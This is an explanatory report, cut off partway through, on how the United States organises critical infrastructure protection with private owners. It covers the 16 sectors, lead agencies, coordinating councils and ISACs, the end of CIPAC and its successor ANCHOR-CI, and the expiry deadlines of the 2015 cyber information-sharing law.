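# Critical infrastructure councils in the United States and proposals to make frontier AI a sector

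## How the United States organises critical infrastructure with its private owners

United States law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on the country's security, its economy, or public health or safety. Examples include electricity grids, water supplies, payment networks and hospitals. Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. One or two federal departments lead the government's work with each sector, the sector's companies form a council to represent them, and most sectors also have a centre that warns its members about threats. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and most of their work with the government under this arrangement is voluntary. The arrangement dates from 1998 and has drawn new attention because of proposals to add a sector for frontier AI developers, the companies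 that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### Why the partnership is voluntary

Congress defined critical infrastructure shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the definition to the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act, part of the USA PATRIOT Act. The definition covers assets "whether physical or virtual", so a computer network can qualify as well as a dam. Whether an asset qualifies depends on what would happen if it stopped working, not on who owns it. The definition lists no industries. Presidents have set the list of sectors by directive, so it can change without a new law.

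The federal government does not run most critical infrastructure and often does not know its weak points, so it depends on owners who are willing to talk, report break-ins and pay for protection. Owners have good reason to guard against their own losses but much less reason to spend money preventing losses to others. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a fire at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to use the public alert system to ask residents to turn down their thermostats, because the whole gas distribution system might otherwise have collapsed, and car makers temporarily stopped production. The utility paid for its own equipment and lost business, while other companies bore their own losses and the public bore the risk.

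A government could close that gap by regulation, as the United States does for some industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, enforces detailed rules on reactor operators. For most sectors, though, successive administrations and Congresses preferred to encourage cooperation by offering companies threat information that only the government holds, analysis of national risks that few companies could produce alone, and a chance to deal with officials outside a regulatory setting. Two laws also make it less risky for companies to share information. A 2002 law keeps confidential the weaknesses that companies report in good faith to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share data on cyber threats.

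Most wealthy democracies have made a similar choice and had similar problems. In a 2019 survey, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development found that owners hold back information when they fear that disclosing a weakness will force them to pay to fix it, and that some companies benefit from a safer system without contributing anything.

### From the 1998 directive to Memorandum 22

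President Clinton set the pattern in 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which directed federal agencies to work with private owners to remove serious vulnerabilities within five years and to avoid new regulation as far as feasible. The directive also prompted industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), member-run bodies that collect and pass on threat information within a sector. Progress was slow, and in December 2000 a commission chartered by Congress reported that the ISACs were "still embryonic" and that the official coordinating the effort had no budget authority.

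After the 2001 attacks Congress created DHS, and in December 2003 President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7, which formalised the sectors and their coordinating councils. The directive was mainly concerned with terrorism and required agencies to inventory the most important assets and protect them. The inventory went badly. According to the department's inspector general, the national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants. San Francisco had entered its light rail system as one asset, while New York had entered each subway station separately.

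Hurricane Katrina in 2005 drew attention to dangers other than terrorism. In February 2013 President Obama replaced the 2003 directive with Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), which made resilience the aim, meaning that a system should keep delivering its service, or recover quickly, when parts of it fail. It took an "all-hazards" approach, covering storms, accidents and cyberattacks as well as terrorism, and dropped the requirement for agencies to list assets. In 2018 Congress turned a DHS directorate into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which took over the department's infrastructure work.

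Until 2021 the duties of the lead departments rested on presidential directives. The defence authorisation act for that year wrote them into statute, calling the departments sector risk management agencies (SRMAs), so a later president could no longer abolish the role by directive. The act also required DHS to review the list of sectors. In its November 2021 report, the department considered adding sectors for space and the bioeconomy but did not formally recommend either.

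President Biden replaced PPD-21 in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (Memorandum 22). The text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), kept the 16 sectors but tightened the rules for protecting them. It confirmed CISA's director as national coordinator. It required every SRMA to put a named official of at least assistant secretary rank in charge of the work, and to produce a risk assessment and a risk management plan for its sector every two years. CISA had to keep a confidential list of "systemically important entities", the organisations whose failure would do the most widespread damage. Intelligence agencies that learned of a specific and credible threat had to notify the relevant departments in good time, and those departments had to warn the target promptly.

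The larger change was in attitude to regulation. Biden's memorandum said that voluntary approaches had reduced risk over the previous decade but were insufficient. Requiring and enforcing minimum standards was to become "a primary responsibility of the Federal Government". Because a memorandum cannot create regulatory power, it told the SRMAs to use their existing authority and to draft requests to Congress where that fell short.

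### The 16 sectors

The table follows the list in the White House memorandum.

| Lead agency (SRMA) | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; Commercial Facilities; Communications; Critical Manufacturing; Dams; Emergency Services; Information Technology; Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government Services and Facilities |
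| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation Systems |
| Defense | Defense Industrial Base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial Services |
| Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and Agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and Public Health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and Wastewater Systems |

DHS leads or shares the lead in ten of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and CISA does the work for the eight that DHS leads alone. Some sectors have recognised subsectors. Energy, for example, has one for electricity and another for oil and natural gas. Sectors also vary greatly in breadth. The information technology sector includes hardware manufacturers, software developers, service providers and the internet itself.

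### Who sits on the councils and centres

A sector coordinating council (SCC) consists of companies that own or run the infrastructure, together with their trade associations. The companies organise the council and write its rules, and no official appoints its members. In ordinary times it advises the government and comments on the sector's risk assessment and plan, and Memorandum 22 requires the SRMA to consult it on both. Its counterpart, the government coordinating council (GCC), consists of the federal, state, local, tribal and territorial agencies with a stake in the sector, and the SRMA chairs it. The two councils meet jointly, and a legal framework called CIPAC allowed them to do so in confidence until DHS ended it in March 2025. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that DHS set up a successor, ANCHOR-CI, in the summer of 2026.

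Neither council takes command in an emergency. Under the White House memorandum, DHS coordinates the federal response to major domestic incidents, though an SRMA may lead the response to some that mainly affect its sector. In a serious cyberattack, CISA helps the victim protect and restore its systems while the FBI pursues the attacker. The memorandum gives the SCCs no operational task except to serve as bodies with which officials can share intelligence through the SRMA. A council's usefulness in a crisis depends on the contacts and habits its members have already built.

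ISACs are closer to daily operations. Many sectors have one, and the National Council of ISACs listed 24 members in July 2025. They run operations centres, hold exercises and write alerts. During a crisis they issue situation reports, often with labels that limit who may read them. In June 2026, after US strikes on Iran, WaterISAC, the centre for water utilities, sent its members a report on possible Iranian retaliation, labelled not to be shared outside the receiving organisation. An ISAC depends on its members' interest. The food and agriculture centre opened in 2002, closed in 2008 for lack of users and returned under that name only in 2023.

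None of these bodies can compel a company to act. A council cannot order a member to repair a weakness, disclose an incident, spend money or attend meetings, and an ISAC cannot make a company respond to its alerts. CISA also has few powers over private owners. Its binding directives apply only to federal agencies. It enforced security rules at chemical plants until July 2023, when the programme expired because the Senate never took up an extension that the House had passed 409 to 1. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring operators to report serious cyber incidents. The agency proposed one in April 2024, and in February 2026 DHS was still arranging public meetings about it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

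Binding rules come from regulators, in sectors that have them, and often only after something has gone wrong. The Transportation Security Administration had authority over pipelines for years but relied on voluntary standards. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, and the agency then issued binding orders requiring operators to report incidents and appoint a cybersecurity coordinator.

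The Congressional Research Service found little rigorous research on whether the voluntary system works, and the results were mixed. A 2013 study concluded that fewer than half the sectors had an active community around these councils, and that the strong ones had well-established trade associations and a specific threat that worried individual companies. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that only one SRMA, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures for tracking whether its efforts had any effect. SRMA officials told the auditors that they had little or no staff or funding set aside for the role. So an outsider who knows that a sector has a council, a lead agency and a centre still knows little about what it gets from them.

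### How a warning reaches a small water utility

When someone finds a flaw in software that organisations use to manage the computers on their networks, a government agency may learn of it from the manufacturer, from a researcher or from intelligence on an attacker already using it. Since July 2026, reports can also come through a clearinghouse. EIN Presswire's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, a government release, describes how the clearinghouse collects reports of flaws from many industries, ranks them, coordinates checks on them and sends out repair instructions. CISA, the Treasury and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) worked with companies to build it.

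CISA then publishes the warning on its website. It can order federal agencies to fix their own systems by a deadline, but it can only advise everyone else. The Environmental Protection Agency, as SRMA for water, can pass the advice directly to utilities, and WaterISAC rewrites it for people who run treatment plants. On 29 May 2026, WaterISAC issued such a notice about a critical flaw that attackers were already exploiting in a management product made by the security company Fortinet. It marked the notice as free for anyone to read.

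At the utility, somebody has to see the notice, know whether the utility uses the product, and have the time and skill to install the repair without interrupting the water supply. In a small town that may be one person, or a contractor who visits once a month. CISA offers free scans for known weaknesses and has advisers in its regional offices who can help. If a scan turns up an exposed system and CISA cannot tell whose it is, the 2021 act lets it subpoena the internet provider for the customer's name and then warn the owner. The operator does not have to act on the warning.

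Information travels even less reliably from operators back to the government. The reporting rule that CISA proposed in 2024 applies mainly to organisations above a certain size, with extra criteria for particular sectors, so a small operator may never have to report a break-in. In March 2025 the administration also cancelled funding that made up half the remaining annual budget of the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. That September, state officials told reporters they were getting less help from CISA's regional offices.

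### The status of Memorandum 22 and the strategies of 2026

Executive Order 14239, which President Trump signed on 18 March 2025, told the national security adviser to review Memorandum 22 and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. The recommendations were due by 14 September 2025. In its March 2026 study, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the adviser had delivered them, and it still treated the memorandum as current policy.

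None of the main texts published since then revokes Memorandum 22. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which the same order had called for by June 2025, came out on 24 June 2026 and does not mention the memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), issued the same month on the cybersecurity of military and intelligence systems, expressly rescinds a 1990 directive and a 2022 Biden memorandum, but not Memorandum 22.

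Memorandum 22 is therefore probably still formally in force. No replacement has been announced, but presidents do not publish every national security directive, so one could have been issued quietly. A replacement would not change the definition of critical infrastructure or the duties of the SRMAs, which are set in statute. It could remove what Biden added, such as the drive for minimum requirements and the duty to pass on threat warnings, and change the current list of sectors, which rests only on a presidential directive.

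The 2026 strategy has already moved away from the memorandum in substance. Biden's text was built on preparing for all threats and hazards. The White House strategy says this all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and replaces it with a ranking of risks based on a National Risk Register. Biden made setting and enforcing minimum standards a federal duty, while Trump's strategy prefers investment with measurable returns to "merely enforcing compliance". It asks states, communities and industries to secure themselves, with the federal government stepping in when a disruption exceeds their means. It also bears directly on the councils, because it calls for the government to simplify how the sectors are run by "reducing redundant advisory bodies", though it does not name them.

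CISA translated this into its own plan, *CISA 2030*, on 26 October 2026. MeriTalk reported that the strategy lowers the priority of "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrates resources on infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm. CISA promises to hunt for intruders already inside critical systems and remove them. ExecutiveGov reports that it will design ways for SRMAs, states and communities to act locally. CISA will also coordinate national efforts to secure new technologies, and *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists superintelligence among them. Most of this is still only planned. CISA has 180 days, until late April 2027, to produce an implementation plan. The risk register meant to guide these choices was due in December 2025, but in October 2026 CISA was still promising to help the White House develop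 it.

The shift away from all hazards has a legal limit that the strategies do not discuss. Federal law defines a sector risk management agency as one that supports its sector "in the all-hazards environment", and Memorandum 22 repeats that definition. A president can tell agencies to rank hazards and spend accordingly, but unless Congress changes the definition, the Environmental Protection Agency's duties to water utilities still cover floods as well as foreign hackers.

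The third document, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), appeared on the evening of 25 November. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, a wire report, says that White House cyber policy and operations teams will move under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, and that the Office of the National Cyber Director will join the same structure. The White House gave no completion date. The reported changes affect who coordinates cyber policy at the top and leave the sectors, the SRMAs and the councils as they were.

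The older planning cycle has meanwhile fallen behind schedule. Memorandum 22 required the SRMAs to submit new sector plans by late January 2025, days after the change of administration, and DHS to submit a new national plan by the end of April. CISA had announced in *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats* that the national plan would replace one from 2013. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still drew on that 2013 plan to describe the sectors, along with sector plans from 2015, which predate CISA.

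### CISA's staff and its list of priority companies

All of these plans depend on CISA, which lost about a third of its workforce in the first year of the second Trump administration, MeriTalk reported, through layoffs and through departures during a 76-day shutdown of DHS. In its 2026 budget request, the administration had also asked Congress to cut the agency from 3,294 positions to 2,324, and its funding for work with industry and the other SRMAs from about $100 million to $38 million. Appropriators in both chambers proposed more money for the agency as a whole than the administration had requested.

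By the summer of 2026 the policy had reversed. In June the acting director, Nick Andersen, announced a drive to hire 329 people, and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, later told lawmakers that the agency would recruit roughly 600 within a year. In late November, according to EdexLive, the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people, would add over 400 more, and was exempt from federal hiring limits. If the third of the workforce that left was about 1,100 people, as the budgeted total implies, the full programme would replace a little over half of them. New recruits also lack the working relationships with companies that the people who left had built.

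CISA is now a smaller agency and has to choose which companies to help. On 17 November Andersen announced that it had picked about 100 companies for talks on strengthening their systems. According to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026), a government working group first identified companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defence. CISA then compared them with five to six years of intelligence on what foreign adversaries seemed to value, such as networks where they had already established access. It gave priority to companies that met both criteria.

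The method resembles the confidential list of systemically important entities in Memorandum 22. Biden's list ranked organisations by the damage their failure would do, while CISA's new list also takes into account whether an enemy has shown an interest in them. That makes sense for an agency with few staff whose main worry is foreign intrusion. It works less well for dangers that do not come from an adversary, or for an industry so new that five years of intelligence would contain little about it. Andersen acknowledged that a hundred companies is only a starting point, because if a port is on the list, CISA has to talk to the port operator and then to its electricity supplier and telephone company.

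## The legal framework for confidential meetings: CIPAC, its end in 2025 and ANCHOR-CI

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 usually requires federal officials who want collective advice from a group of companies to seek it in public. The act can apply when a sector coordinating council (SCC) meets with government agencies. DHS has kept such meetings private by exempting first the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and, since the summer of 2026, its successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Companies also rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

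### What FACA requires

FACA generally applies when an agency sets up or uses a group to obtain collective advice and at least one member is not a federal employee. The group's name does not matter. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) lists task forces, panels, working groups and councils among the groups that can be covered. Ordinary conversations between one company and one agency fall outside the law because a single company giving its own view is not a committee.

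Before creating a committee, the agency must give public notice and determine that the committee is in the public interest, according to ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a summary by the federal body that studies administrative procedure. The agency must also file a charter and choose members whose views are fairly balanced. A federal official approves each agenda and attends each meeting. The agency normally announces each meeting at least 15 days ahead in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Members of the public may attend and submit statements, and afterwards they can read the minutes and the committee's papers. Congress wanted the public to know how many committees there were, who sat on them, what they did and what they cost, according to the findings in the U.S. Code (2023).

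These rules suit a panel on dietary guidelines, but they work much less well for an electricity company that has just found a flaw in its control software. If the flaw let an outsider open circuit breakers and had no fix yet, the company would want to tell other utilities, the software's manufacturer and several agencies that day. Under FACA it would normally have to wait two weeks, and attackers could learn where to look from the published agenda. The minutes would later identify the company to its competitors, its regulators and any lawyer preparing a lawsuit.

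FACA allows an agency to close all or part of a meeting if the head of the agency determines in writing that the discussion falls within a listed category, such as classified information or trade secrets. The agency still publishes a notice, which can be shorter in exceptional circumstances, and keeps minutes. A company would therefore have to trust officials to make the right determination each time, before it had told them what it wanted to discuss.

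### Section 871 and the creation of CIPAC

Congress wrote some exemptions into FACA itself, including one for advisory committees of the Central Intelligence Agency. For DHS, section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 instead allows the secretary of homeland security to create advisory committees and exempt any of them from FACA. The secretary must publish a notice in the Federal Register announcing the committee, its purpose and its membership. The committee ends after two years unless the secretary extends it in writing. Each extension can last up to two years, and there is no limit on the number of extensions.

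DHS used this power to establish CIPAC on 24 March 2006, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023). Successive secretaries kept the exemption and renewed the charter about every two years. According to CISA, the last renewal was on 9 September 2024 and would have extended CIPAC into September 2026.

Congress allowed the secretary to create a body like CIPAC but did not establish CIPAC itself by statute, so a later secretary could abolish it with another notice and without a vote in Congress.

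### How a CIPAC meeting worked

CIPAC served mainly as legal cover for the paired councils of each sector and a council that worked across sectors. An SCC could meet on its own without the exemption, but CIPAC mattered when the companies met officials and wanted to advise them as a group.

Some SCCs consisted mostly of senior people from operating companies, while others also admitted trade associations. The government coordinating council (GCC) had two co-chairs, one from the SRMA and one from DHS, according to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). In the energy sector, for example, they came from the Department of Energy and DHS.

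The exemption freed the councils from most of FACA's procedural requirements. *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop opinion article by a former CISA staff member, describes the effects. The councils could meet in private, at short notice and without public notice. They could pick members for expertise rather than for a balance of views, and they did not have to keep the public records that FACA requires.

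The discussions stayed closed, but some information was public. CISA's archived web page *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* offered the charters and membership lists for all 16 sectors, along with meeting agendas, including one for a joint meeting of the chemical sector's two councils on 17 December 2020.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, also continued to apply. The former CISA official calls the belief that it did not "a common misconception". A journalist could request an official's notes from a CIPAC meeting, and the agency would have to release them or cite a FOIA exemption. One exemption covers confidential business information, so a company's account of its own weak points would often have stayed secret. An official's summary of what the industry thought of a proposed rule would have been harder to withhold on that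 ground.

### Liability and antitrust protection

Many accounts say CIPAC provided liability protections as well as privacy. Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI lacks "the liability protections contained in CIPAC", and WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) warned water utilities of the same gap. Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned electricity utilities, told Congress that CIPAC's liability protections were critical to open dialogue, according to Paubox, a secure email vendor.

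Section 871 allows the secretary to set aside one law, FACA. It does not let the secretary shield companies from lawsuits, antitrust enforcement or their regulators. CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) cites that section and the department's general duties towards infrastructure as the basis for CIPAC, and neither confers immunity. The charter dealt with matters such as the formation, governance and responsibilities of the councils, according to the Federal Register (2020). It could not have conferred immunity either, because a cabinet secretary cannot waive antitrust law in a departmental charter. If competing utilities had agreed at a CIPAC meeting to boycott a supplier, the presence of officials would not have made the agreement lawful.

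Companies still had some reason to feel safer in CIPAC meetings. A closed meeting with no public minutes gives plaintiffs and regulators less information to use, and companies could bring information that other statutes protected. If a company submits details of a weakness to DHS under the 2002 law on critical infrastructure information, the government cannot release them under FOIA, and neither officials nor outsiders may use them directly in a civil lawsuit. The 2015 information-sharing law added protections for cyber data. A corporate lawyer who approved attendance at a CIPAC meeting probably had all of these protections in mind. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders "counted on the legal protections built into the old CIPAC framework". They may well have believed this, but the protection against lawsuits came from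 other laws.

Even if DHS restored the CIPAC charter in full, companies would gain no immunity, because only Congress can grant it.

### What the 2015 law protects

The 2015 information-sharing law allows a company to monitor its own network for attacks and to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with other companies or the government. Indicators include technical traces of an intrusion and descriptions of security flaws. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

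*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists several protections for companies that follow the rules. Competitors can exchange the data without breaking antitrust law. Sharing a document with the government does not waive attorney-client privilege, and officials must treat commercial information as confidential. The federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing itself, and regulators generally may not use the shared data as grounds for action against a company's lawful activities.

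The protection is limited in ways that affect council meetings. It covers only the act of sharing, so customers can still sue a company whose poor security let the attackers in. It also covers only cyber threats, so it does not protect a utility that tells officials it is short of spare transformers or a hospital that describes how long its fuel would last. When a company shares data with the federal government, immunity from lawsuits also generally depends on using DHS's electronic channel. A security chief who described an intrusion aloud at a joint council meeting would usually not have met that condition, although other protections in the law could still have applied.

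Wiley Rein says the law strengthened the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state campaign against American telephone networks, and that the cooperation led to warnings for 80 other countries. The firm advises companies that want the law renewed, so its account is partly advocacy.

### Two lapses and a deadline

Congress passed the 2015 law for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just as a government shutdown began. About six weeks later, the agreement that reopened the government extended it to 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until 3 February, when President Trump signed a funding act that renewed it to 30 September 2026, with retroactive effect. The funding act changed only the law's expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*.

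The Senate approved another stopgap funding bill by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August (MeriTalk, *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*), and the House accepted it in early September. The bill moved the expiry of the cyber information-sharing law to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

A longer renewal has support in both parties. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, who wants any renewal to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries tried to bypass him in early November by asking lawmakers to extend the law to 2035 through the annual defence authorisation bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge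 Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The December deadline still stood on 23 November, when Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) noted that the Government Accountability Office had just published a report in which experts called for a long-term renewal. The report did not mention the two lapses or the approaching deadline.

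Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the first lapse appeared to have had little effect on data sharing. This is some evidence against the industry's case for the protections, but companies may have expected Congress to restore the law, as it did, and a longer lapse could have a different effect. Lawyers would have to assume that new sharing was unprotected, although information shared before the expiry would keep its protection.

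More depends on the law now than in 2025. In July 2026 several trade associations wrote to House leaders that, according to the administration, Gold Eagle, the new federal clearinghouse for software flaws, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the law. The clearinghouse asks companies to report flaws in products that their competitors may also use or sell, so the antitrust exemption and confidentiality rules apply directly to its work.

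### The end of CIPAC in March 2025

On 19 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14217, which aimed to shrink the federal bureaucracy and its advisory committees. DHS announced CIPAC's end in the Federal Register on 12 March, and CISA's archived page *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)* links the termination to that order. Kristi Noem, then DHS secretary, also closed many of the department's other advisory bodies. Smart Cities Dive reported that the administration gave little explanation beyond saying that CIPAC was not flexible enough for modern threats.

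All 16 SCCs lost their legal mechanism for advising the government as a group. The councils continued to exist because companies had organised them, and any member could still call an agency on its own. CISA still worked with companies on cyber threats through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the Department of Energy still had its Energy Threat Analysis Center, and the National Security Agency still had a centre for cooperation with industry. The former CISA official argues that none of these was a substitute for a standing forum where a whole sector and its agencies could settle how best to help operators.

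Operators told reporters that the loss was serious. Several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that owners felt blindsided and that many lost access to threat intelligence and support they relied on. Members of Congress objected immediately, according to the former CISA official.

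Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who took part in the councils and wanted them back. The press accounts do not list which meetings DHS cancelled or identify an attack that the councils would have helped to stop. The termination also coincided with CISA's heavy loss of staff, so some of the missing help might have disappeared anyway. The narrowest claim, that sectors stopped raising certain subjects, has the best support because several representatives reported it and it follows directly from the law.

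The gap lasted almost 16 months. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that Chinese hackers were trying to secure lasting access to American infrastructure during that time. US officials believe the hackers could use this access to disrupt services in a future crisis.

### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

While DHS worked on a replacement for CIPAC, nine large companies in finance, energy and communications launched the non-profit Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026. The founding members were AIG, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, JPMorganChase, Lumen Technologies, Mastercard, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. The alliance grew out of the Tri-Sector Executive Working Group, through which companies in the three industries had cooperated for more than a decade, so the end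 of CIPAC was not its only cause. Its stated tasks include identifying risks that cross sectors, testing plans for a joint response and coordinating companies during a crisis.

The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure expanded quickly. T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response* reported that membership had reached nearly 50 companies in six sectors. On 25 November the Alliance announced that chief executives from six more sectors had joined, including healthcare, chemicals, and food and agriculture, which brought it to 12 of the 16 federal sectors. It also published advice for chief executives on preparing for the cyberattacks that AI makes easier.

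Such a private association has more legal freedom than a council that an agency manages. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that FACA did not cover an American Bar Association committee that gave the government confidential opinions on possible judges. The bar association had created the committee itself, and the court refused to read the act as covering every private group that officials consult. The Alliance can probably talk to agencies on similar terms, as long as no agency runs it. An SCC might make the same argument, but the argument is weaker the more the government controls the council's membership and agenda.

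But the Alliance cannot replace the councils. It has no government side, and its members choose whom to admit. Its founders are very large companies, and the operator of a small water system shares little with JPMorganChase beyond relying on the same electricity and telephone networks. The Alliance says it wants members of every size and keeps in contact with the ISACs and the councils.

### ANCHOR-CI

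The plan for a replacement was in final review in Noem's office by early 2026, according to CyberScoop, but turmoil in the department's leadership then delayed it. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, was reportedly sympathetic to operators who felt that DHS had abandoned them. The department announced ANCHOR-CI on 30 June 2026 and published the founding notice in the Federal Register the next day.

Its councils give collective advice to the secretary of homeland security through CISA's director, as Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026) summarises the notice. There are four kinds:

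| Kind of council | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Sector | One of the 16 sectors, through an SCC and a GCC as under CIPAC |
| Cross-sector | Threats and dependencies that affect several sectors at once |
| Industry | An industry that spans several sectors or has no natural place in one |
| Regional | The risks of a particular area, with a place for rural operators |

Industry councils are the main new feature. Cloud providers, data centre operators and commercial space companies serve many sectors without clearly belonging to any of them. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official who now runs a non-profit for cross-sector cooperation, lists these among the industries that the old system struggled to place. She also mentions advanced technology firms, which could include AI developers. It is less clear how CISA will organise the regional councils. It could set up one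 for each of its ten regional offices, or base them on particular dangers such as earthquakes in the Pacific Northwest.

The larger change is that CISA has to approve the councils, their leaders, their member organisations and their outside experts under ANCHOR-CI, whereas each SCC chose its own members and wrote its own rules under CIPAC. CISA's director can also appoint companies that no council has proposed, and can remove members. Each council must represent its community, with members of different sizes and locations.

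There is a reasonable case for letting the director appoint council members. The former CISA official, who worked with SCCs for more than a decade, recalls stagnant memberships, barriers to newcomers and recommendations of uneven quality. The director can bring in a company that established firms would prefer to keep out. But the same power could make the councils less frank, because a company that thinks CISA's warnings arrive too late or are useless now has to say so to the agency that decides whether it keeps its seat. Murray expects supporters to stress consistency and accountability, and critics to worry about bureaucracy and the loss of independence.

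Some early complaints about ANCHOR-CI wrongly imply that CIPAC was different. One is that ANCHOR-CI lacks liability protection, which CIPAC never provided either. Jennifer Lyn Walker, who directs infrastructure cyber defence at WaterISAC, also expressed concern about the "limited terms", meaning ANCHOR-CI's initial life of two years. Section 871 required CIPAC to be renewed on the same cycle. CyberScoop described the exemption from open-meeting law as a key difference between the two, although CIPAC had held that exemption since 2006.

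The notice leaves out much of the detail that the CIPAC charter contained. Murray found no provisions on ethics, the conduct of meetings, membership lists or record-keeping, and expects CISA to put them in later bylaws. CISA does have to post an agenda for each meeting, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications and technology professionals. No ANCHOR-CI council was publicly known to have met by late November 2026, almost five months after the notice.

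### The argument over closed meetings

The case for openness starts from the reason for passing FACA. Companies that advise the government in private can shape rules that bind them, while others affected by those rules, such as customers, workers, smaller competitors and local residents, do not hear the advice and cannot answer it. Memorandum 22 made this concern more serious because it sought minimum standards and also required consultation with the SCCs. FACA would have required balanced membership, which is the safeguard a company's critics would miss most. Under ANCHOR-CI, officials could also fill a council with companies that agree with them and then cite its advice as the industry's view.

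Defenders of closed councils reply that a meeting about an unfixed weakness usually won't happen unless it is private. The sectors' silence on sensitive subjects after March 2025 supports this claim, although the evidence for that silence is what industry representatives told reporters. Defenders can also point out that the councils only advise officials, who make the decisions. A binding rule normally has to go through public notice and comment, where anyone can object, and FOIA still applies to what the government writes down.

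That reply is strong for threat information and weaker for policy advice. Nobody outside the meeting needs to know which circuit breakers an intruder could open. But an industry's opinion on whether the government should require better locks is ordinary lobbying, and keeping it secret does little for security. Section 871 does not distinguish between the two, so the exemption covers both, though DHS justified it by the sensitivity of security discussions.

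An advisory committee can close its sensitive discussions and keep the rest open. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of senior executives, did this under FACA for decades, but it met on a planned schedule and mostly produced long studies. Sector councils would need a faster arrangement for emergencies, such as a standing exemption for threat briefings and incidents, with open sessions or published minutes for advice on rules. DHS could adopt this arrangement in ANCHOR-CI's bylaws without asking Congress, since section 871 allows the secretary to exempt councils from FACA but does not prevent the department from publishing their advice.

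## Electricity: a council of chief executives

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) represents American electricity companies when they plan with the federal government for disasters and attacks. This sector coordinating council (SCC) reserves its seats for chief executives or people of similar rank, who deal directly with the secretary of energy and, in the largest emergencies, with the White House. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel that advises the president, called the ESCC a model for other sectors, according to the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2017). The panel was not a neutral judge, since it had proposed the talks that led to the ESCC and then held a seat on its steering committee.

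### Who sits on the council

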